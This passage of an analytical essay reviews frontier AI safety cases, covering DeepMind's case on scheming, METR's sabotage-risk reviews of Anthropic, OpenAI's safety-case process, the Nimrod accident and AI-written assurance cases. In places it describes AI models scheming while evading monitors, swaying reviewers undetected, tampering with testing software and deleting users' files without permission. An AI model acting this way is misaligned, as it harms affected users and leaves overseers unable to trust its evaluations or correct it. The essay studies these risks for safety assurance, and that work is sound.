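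The reviewers object that DeepMind relies almost entirely on evaluations without arguing that this one type of evidence is sufficient. The tests record what a model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that does not understand its situation from one that understands it and chooses not to act. The reviewers add that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around 1 in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that nobody can do this by testing a black box.

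**Reliance on human oversight.** DeepMind does not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. An AI system may produce more output than people can check, and many copies of it may share the same fault. Reviewers may get tired or trust the model too readily. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

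Reviewers criticized reliance on testing the product alone. A test result for one version of a model may not apply to the next unless the developer controls and checks every change. The testing software could be faulty, or a model deployed inside the company could tamper with it. Test scores also provide no evidence of whether managers would resist commercial pressure or whether the safety staff are competent.

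The argument about oversight is the most useful to DeepMind because it identifies specific facts that DeepMind could supply. The 1-in-a-billion standard is much less helpful for comparing models, because it would rule out every safety case that rests mainly on behavioural tests, however good the tests were. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to DeepMind.

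The counter-case about evaluations succeeds if any one of its six sub-arguments is strong enough. The reviewers criticise this kind of either/or argument in DeepMind's case, but a challenger can justify it more easily, since a single fatal flaw is enough to defeat a safety case. The team drew detailed charts for two of the counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space, so readers can't judge whether drawing them improved the arguments.

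### What the method contributed

The team's first reading is the best indication of how much of this a good reviewer would have found without structured analysis. Each member read the case and listed doubts before that analysis began. Together, the lists contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and every member could see that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance found more problems.

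This suggests that expertise mattered more than the later steps, but the comparison is imperfect. The members had finished studying CAE and Assurance 2.0 only a week earlier, and may have found the problems quickly because that training had taught them what to look for. DeepMind had also drawn its argument as a chart, which would have made an informal reading easier.

The structured work lasted about six weeks and produced some results that would have been hard to get from a single reading, such as the 11-component model and the check of DeepMind's sources. But experts given six weeks without Assurance 2.0 might also have checked the sources and asked how employees would use the model.

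Structure also failed to preserve everything. At the end of the project, the team compared its findings with the original lists and discovered four significant points that it had not developed:

- The case addresses whether the model can scheme, and not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it to a degree.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
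- DeepMind presents an inability argument but relies on human oversight, which belongs in a control argument.

At least the last of these seems too important to leave in an appendix. If the case is really a control argument, better capability tests cannot complete it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reuses DeepMind's case within a larger one and reaches a similar view. The larger case depends mainly on control measures, and the paper finds a strong argument for dropping the inability branch. Many of the defeaters inherited from DeepMind's case would be fatal to an inability argument alone but matter less when the case relies mostly on other safeguards.

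That may be a sensible way to repair the case, but it makes the counter-case about human oversight more important. The paper also leaves some defeaters open and warns readers not to treat them as evidence that the case will fail. That warning is reasonable as a comment on the system's safety, but in Assurance 2.0 the open defeaters would still leave the top claim unsupported.

The reviewers conclude that the Assurance 2.0 methodology enabled them to find important problems. Their evidence for this is limited, because no second team reviewed the same case using a different method. Robin Bloomfield, one of the two developers of Assurance 2.0, helped design the review and write the paper. His involvement makes it more likely that the team applied the method properly, but he also has an interest in its success.

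Much of the effort came from working without DeepMind, because the reviewers had to define severe harm, model the system and analyse its risks themselves. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing material and resumed once they had it. A developer could save outside reviewers much of this effort by publishing its own definition of severe harm, system model and risk analysis with its safety case.

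### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments. In 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, which here means acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

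Anthropic made the same kind of argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and again gave METR an unredacted report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several sub-claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR also said its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities.

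This shows what METR's confidence depends on. It is also a reason for caution, because a model may have hidden its sabotage, and a board deciding whether to release a model cannot wait for evidence that only the release will provide.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) organises its findings by topic rather than around a formal chart. It first summarises Anthropic's argument, then assesses matters such as whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. METR found that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly.

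A review in prose can still find a gap in an argument's logic. In spring 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, a possibility Anthropic's argument misses. A reviewer using CAE might have found the same gap by asking for the side-claim that full automation is the only route to the harm. METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a survey, because METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

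The difference between METR's agreement and the DeepMind reviewers' rejection can't be attributed to notation, because the two teams assessed different claims about different models and METR had access to confidential material. The DeepMind reviewers asked whether the published argument justified its conclusion. METR also gave its own view of whether the conclusion was right, based partly on evidence from public deployment. An argument can have serious gaps and still reach a true conclusion, so a board would benefit from answers to both questions.

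METR's reviews also led to more than one round of discussion. METR assessed the February version of the Opus 4.6 report and a version it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later one (METR, 2026). The team that reviewed DeepMind's case recommends this kind of exchange but could provide only a first response.

Even with confidential access, a reviewer of a developer's argument starts from what the developer chose to write. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR instead did its own assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. An assessor who does this is freer to consider threats that a developer has left out, but has to do much of the analysis that a safety case would otherwise provide.

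### What OpenAI asks of its own safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does, and one that acts through software tools could cause harm during training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can easily make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

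A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing all affected training if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case.

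These rules resemble parts of Assurance 2.0. The dissent report serves the same purpose as a search for defeaters or a counter-case, and the pause makes the case valid only while its assumptions remain true. The rules describe a process for challenging and approving a case but don't require a notation or set a threshold for evidence, so two teams could follow them and produce arguments of very different quality. The veto's usefulness depends on how well the leaders understand the case, and the author of the dissent report works for the company whose project may be stopped.

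By November, OpenAI said it had already introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or deployment. That month, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can get access to unfinished models, training data, source code and staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

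Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 24 person-months, six times the effort behind the review of DeepMind's case. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce any.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
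- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The four claims supporting the conclusion are not independent lines of evidence. The evidence from evaluations and internal use counts for much less if a model can hide its reasoning, because assessors might miss an attempt at subversion. The claim about detectability is therefore partly a warrant for those two. A chart could show this by placing it beneath both, so that readers are less likely to count the same assurance three times.

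OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo has far better access than the DeepMind reviewers had, but outsiders may still be unable to trace every conclusion to its evidence.

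### Experiments on reviewers

None of these reviews can show whether a structured argument helps people find flaws, because each team examined its material in only one way. Controlled experiments on this question seem very scarce, and apparently none has been done on frontier AI safety cases.

A useful experiment would give two groups of similar reviewers the same safety argument and the same amount of time. One group would read it in prose and the other as a CAE or GSN chart. The researchers would plant flaws in both versions and compare how many each group found. They would also have to count false alarms, since a method that makes reviewers more suspicious will lead them to object to sound steps.

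Finding enough qualified people would be hard. If 40% of readers notice a particular flaw in prose and 60% notice it in a chart, then under the usual statistical conventions the researchers would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer people by planting several flaws, but readers who find one flaw are more likely to find others, so ten flaws would not give ten times as much information.

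Review teams could collect some evidence with less work. The team that examined DeepMind's case had six lists of doubts written before the structured analysis and a list of 20 defeaters written after it. It could have published the six lists and marked which of the 20 defeaters were already on them. A second team could then have spent six weeks on the same case without using Assurance 2.0. With only one team using each approach, the result would still depend heavily on who was on the teams, but it would give some indication of whether Assurance 2.0 helped reviewers find anything that extra time alone would not.

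## How a well-structured case can hide weak evidence

Without experiments, nobody can rule out that formal structure makes people worse at judging a safety argument. A chart with 60 boxes looks like the product of long, careful work. In the chart, a claim supported by decades of operating records looks the same as one supported by a guess. A reader who has checked that every claim has evidence beneath it may feel she has checked the evidence itself. She might have been more sceptical of the same argument in a two-page memo, because she would have read it as the writer's opinion.

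The term "safety case" also has authority from its use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers rely on the record of safety cases in those industries without adopting many of the practices behind it. That record also includes some serious failures.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and crashed near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and ignited on a hot-air duct close to the fuel tanks. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier.

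Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems produced a safety case for the Nimrod fleet on behalf of a Ministry of Defence team, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make clear how many when it presented the results. QinetiQ supported the case without reading the reports.

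Some of the evidence was also wrong. The safety case rated a fuel leak as "improbable", which it defined as something that might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The Air Force's board of inquiry found an average of about 40 leaks a year in the fault records.

The leak rating shows how a formal category can make a bad estimate look authoritative. A reader who saw "improbable" in a table would have had no reason to suspect that the maintenance records contradicted it. The open hazards are a different problem. The reports did record them, so a careful reader could have seen that the work was unfinished, but the people responsible for checking did not insist on finishing it.

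Haddon-Cave wanted the military to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that their authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Clymer and colleagues have since suggested that regulators of frontier AI review a risk case alongside each safety case.

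The Nimrod case shows that a large, formal document can pass through several organisations without anyone testing its main assumption. However, one accident cannot show how often safety cases mislead people, and the same team might have written an equally careless report in ordinary prose.

### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that asking engineers to show that a system is safe is part of the problem, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and explain away the rest. Engineers asked to show how the system could kill someone will look for different things, and Leveson wanted them to put their effort into that task.

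Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar objection to AI safety cases in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers by putting them in the frame of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks the effects would be worse because an AI company very likely would not stop if its researchers failed to make a good case, and because there would be pressure to make the company look as good as possible.

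He would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, employee interviews, broken commitments and places where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. A report would not have to conclude how high the risk is. Outside experts would review it and say whether the company's redactions had removed anything important.

Greenblatt also gives the main argument against his own proposal, which is that evidence about frontier AI will probably be sparse and companies can avoid looking for evidence that reflects badly on them. If a developer only has to report the evidence it has, people may naturally conclude that nobody has found a compelling reason to stop, whereas if it has to make a safety case and cannot, the natural conclusion is that it should pause.

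He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to lead mostly to bad ones. He also expects that "the developer failed to demonstrate safety" would not be alarming enough to make anyone act. He is open to developers writing a safety case and including it in the risk report for others to criticise.

Much of this disagreement is about enforcement. A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence, so an operator that cannot make its case loses money until it can. If a developer decides for itself whether its case is good enough, a failed case may have no consequences, and Greenblatt has much more reason to worry. But his alternative depends on the same people, and he concedes that those writing a risk report could still face strong pressure to downplay concerns.

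### Tests without a hazard analysis

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is echoing a familiar safety-engineering complaint about "paper safety", in which a safety case is used only to rubber-stamp a decision. They blame the way AI researchers build their cases. In established practice, engineers first define the system and its surroundings, then identify hazards (potential sources of harm). They eliminate each hazard if they can and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case explains and justifies this work. Feakins and colleagues find little of this work behind frontier AI cases, which rest mainly on tests of a finished model.

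A safety case that starts from tests for catastrophic capabilities can omit the early signs of a problem. Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask what this limit means for goal misspecification, in which training rewards something other than what the developers wanted. It would be odd to call goal misspecification a hazard only once it could cause harm on that scale.

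A hazard log, in which engineers record hazards and what they have done about them, would reveal an overlooked hazard sooner. In 2026, for example, the press reported that OpenAI models had deleted people's files without asking. This is far from a catastrophe, but an engineer who logged it would ask why the model takes destructive actions without permission, and what would happen if it did so with access to a hospital's records. A developer that tests only whether a model can help build a weapon would have no reason to ask these questions.

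This is a good argument for beginning earlier, but it does not fully answer Greenblatt. He worries about what employees will look for when their company wants to release a product, and the same employees would carry out the hazard analysis. The Nimrod safety case included a hazard analysis that gave each hazard a rating and a status, but it still failed because the people doing the work did not expect to find anything.

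### How little black-box tests can establish

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that even honest and careful testing is not enough on its own when a decision requires very high confidence, and that engineers also need to understand thoroughly how the critical components work inside. In the first version of the paper, they noted that such near-complete understanding is considered infeasible for AI.

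More tests cannot make up for this. The protection system in Bloomfield and Littlewood's example needed about 4,600 tests without a failure to justify 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the target failure rate, so a rate below 1 in a billion would need about 4.6 billion tests, which would take nearly 146 years at one test per second. Attackers also deliberately use a model in ways that its testers did not expect.

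Rare failures matter more for a model with many users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous help for one prompt in a million. A developer that tests 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. If people then send the model 100 million prompts a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. The developer could still truthfully report 10,000 tests without a failure, which would look impressive.

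Bloomfield and Rushby propose depending less on the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that attention has moved from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they call the opposite of what is needed. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they draw on the engineering of systems such as flight controls, and their first question to AI developers is what the system is. The answer should include the safeguards around the model. Bloomfield explains in his slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025) that guards make it possible to understand a system's safety with only limited knowledge of its components. A factory robot can have a simple device that cuts the power when its arm moves too fast, and engineers can assure that device by ordinary methods without knowing why the AI moved the arm.

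The approach works best when the harm can be defined by something a simple device can measure, such as the speed of a robot arm. No such device can measure whether an answer about chemistry would help a terrorist, so the guard is often another AI model, which must also be shown to be reliable. For such harms, a developer that has only test results should make a weaker claim, because 10,000 tests cannot show that a risk is as low as one in a billion, however the claims and warrants are arranged.

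### What happens when the developer controls the case

Defenders of structured cases can accept all of this and still prefer them to prose. A chart makes it easier for critics to locate a missing argument that prose can hide behind a "therefore". Feakins and colleagues, for example, pointed to such a gap in the cyber template's claim about novel attacks and asked for the missing argument. If a case in Assurance 2.0 is found unsupported, the method has worked, because it has stopped someone from treating thin evidence as enough.

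Writing a case can also teach the developer about its own evidence. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* comes from a speaker who had spent more than two years on the subject, including writing detailed cases for hypothetical future models. For a real deployment, the team had to find out exactly what security and interpretability evidence the company had, which changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". This is a developer's opinion of its own work, but a list of test scores probably would not have had the same effect.

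The defence is much weaker when one organisation draws the case, chooses the defeaters and decides when they are closed. In the earlier example of a hacking test, one low score raised a reviewer's confidence that the model lacked the skill from 0.5 to 0.70. Suppose the developer runs three independent tests of this kind and cites only the lowest score. A capable model has a 40% chance of a low score on each test, so its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A model without the skill is almost certain to get one. The reviewer's confidence should therefore rise only to 0.56.

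The chart and the report it cites would be the same in both situations. This can happen without dishonesty. If the first two scores are surprisingly high, a team that expects the model to fail may look for a technical fault, find one, and discard the results. It would probably not look as hard for a fault in a low score.

A defeater such as "the developer may have left out other tests" would expose the problem, but the developer is least likely to think of it. A developer that does think of it can close the defeater by stating that it followed its normal procedures. If the developer closes the defeaters it finds easy and leaves out the rest, the result is the inflated confidence that Gohar and colleagues warn about.

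Whether structure exposes gaps depends on who can examine the case. An outside reviewer needs a record of every test the developer ran, including the ones it discarded. The reviewer also needs the right to add defeaters and to decide whether the developer's answers to them are good enough. A developer could make this review easier by registering its tests and pass marks before it sees any results. The Nimrod safety case shows that formal independence is not enough, because an independent adviser also has to read the reports and be willing to refuse to approve the case.

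### Safety cases written by AI

In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) raises the newer worry that AI can now produce safety cases that look coherent without any human understanding behind them. British nuclear regulators treat safety cases as a way for operators to show that they understand their risks. This was reasonable when a case took months of work, because people could hardly write a good one without learning how the plant worked.

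Reviewers may think they understand a well-structured case when they don't. Psychologists have found that people think they understand how complex things work until someone asks them to explain it step by step. They call this the illusion of explanatory depth. A fluent, well-organised argument could strengthen the illusion, since each step seems obvious as the reader goes through it.

Bloomfield has a stake in automation himself. He worked on a research tool that builds CAE cases from a top claim, a description of the system, evidence and a set of formal theories. The hope is that reviewers can concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply, because "the rest is knitting". He then looked for defeaters to his own hypothesis that this would help, and identified five main ones:

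- A language model may produce a structure that is plausible but wrong, with errors that reviewers find hard to detect.
- Many fields have no formal theories for the tool to use.
- Checking a theory may require as much understanding as reviewing the whole case.
- People may discuss and challenge a case less when it reaches them already finished.
- The case may hang together but have lost touch with how people operate the system.

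Bloomfield had already found signs of the first problem in an experiment he presented in March 2025. Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form, and it changed or lost the meaning of 36 of them, about 13%. For example, it reduced "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". Translating the claims back into English helped reveal omissions, but this check can miss an error in the first translation if the model carries it through the second. Current models are much better than the one he used, so the 13% is out of date, but the check has this weakness whichever model does the translating.

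Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in a report on a software project. He then estimated how many they had missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. If two people each catch and tag fish from the same lake, a small overlap between their catches suggests that many fish remain. With 40 defeaters on the list, he estimated a total of about 70. He presents this as speculation. The true number could be considerably higher, because the method assumes that the two searches are independent. Models with similar training data tend to find the same defeaters and miss the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

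The models missed the defeater Bloomfield judged most important, although they found the general class it belonged to. He thought discussing defeaters with a model could support understanding, but also found that it was "somewhat addictive" and could displace actual thought. After reading 40 competent objections, an engineer may well feel that her search is complete.

An AI system that takes part in its own assurance creates a further risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and four others, August 2026) lists some ways it could interfere: it might manipulate the case, influence the review, or make the argument too complicated for the decision-maker to follow.

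### Asking decision-makers to show their understanding

The same paper proposes a remedy that consists of two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, is an Assurance 2.0 case with some extra analyses. Whoever writes it has to show that the argument is consistent and that evidence supports it. They also have to list their simplifications, explain why each is close enough to the truth for this decision, compare the case with outside sources, and explain any surprising differences.

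An Understanding Basis also includes a check for "pathological coherence", where a case is coherent only because someone has left out whatever did not fit. The check covers, for example, whether the case excludes awkward facts, glosses over expert dissent, or works only because someone has narrowed the definition of the system. Honest answers to these questions might have undermined the Nimrod team's belief that the aircraft was safe anyway.

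The second document is the Personal Understanding Statement, in which the person making the decision claims that she understands enough to make it. She has to cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, she gives evidence that she can reason about it, explain it, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it, and say how it should be revised.

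No executive can master every part of a large case, so she may rely on other people's understanding if she says where she does so and why she trusts them. She also keeps a register of what she does not understand and whether her decision depends on it. For example, a board member might know that 40 hacking puzzles stand in for real attacks, but not how the evaluators chose the pass mark. Because the conclusion depends on the pass mark, she has to learn how they chose it, justify trusting them, or decline to decide. If she does not know which programming language the puzzles used, she can probably record that and move on.

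The proposed tests make it harder for someone presenting a safety case to bluff. The presenter might have to turn part of the chart into a narrative in their own words, defend the case without help from AI, or respond to a plausible but flawed AI-generated argument.

### The two trials

A team of four, including a research leader and Bloomfield, who developed the method, tried it over 12 weeks. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Team members played the expert who writes the case and the executive who decides whether to use the agent.

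The team found that it could not make a case for deploying the agent as first proposed. It limited the agent to product development and widened the system to include the software process and the robots' own safeguards. It then changed the executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. By comparing the case with government guidance on human insiders, the team also found dangers it had missed, such as an AI agent influencing employees or helping a malicious employee gain access.

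The team concludes that the method improved the engineering. That seems fair, and a cautious company should scale back its decision to match the evidence, as the team did. But the team had no real agent to test and no evidence yet for the new controls, and the case was too immature for an assessment of residual doubt. The top claim's target of 1 in 10,000 had no derivation. The team reported no pathological coherence, but it was checking its own work, and it acknowledged elsewhere that the case still contained a branch it considered flawed.

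The trial provides little evidence of whether the method measures understanding. The team designed tests for every combination of subject and ability, but nobody took them. The main evidence is that writing the statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped to build the case. This is encouraging, but they had no product to release and nothing to lose by admitting ignorance. A real trial would need executives to take the tests, and assessors who could tell a well-rehearsed answer from a good one. The team also does not resolve how a chief executive could justify relying on a technology chief, who relies in turn on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

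In the second trial, the team applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that building superintelligent AI with current techniques would lead to human extinction. The team sketched the argument as a chart and identified some of its less well-supported parts, but ran out of time to produce a Personal Understanding Statement. They still expected that one would be useful, perhaps to a head of government, who would have to rely heavily on experts. People usually trust experts because of their record with similar systems, but no expert has a record with superintelligence.
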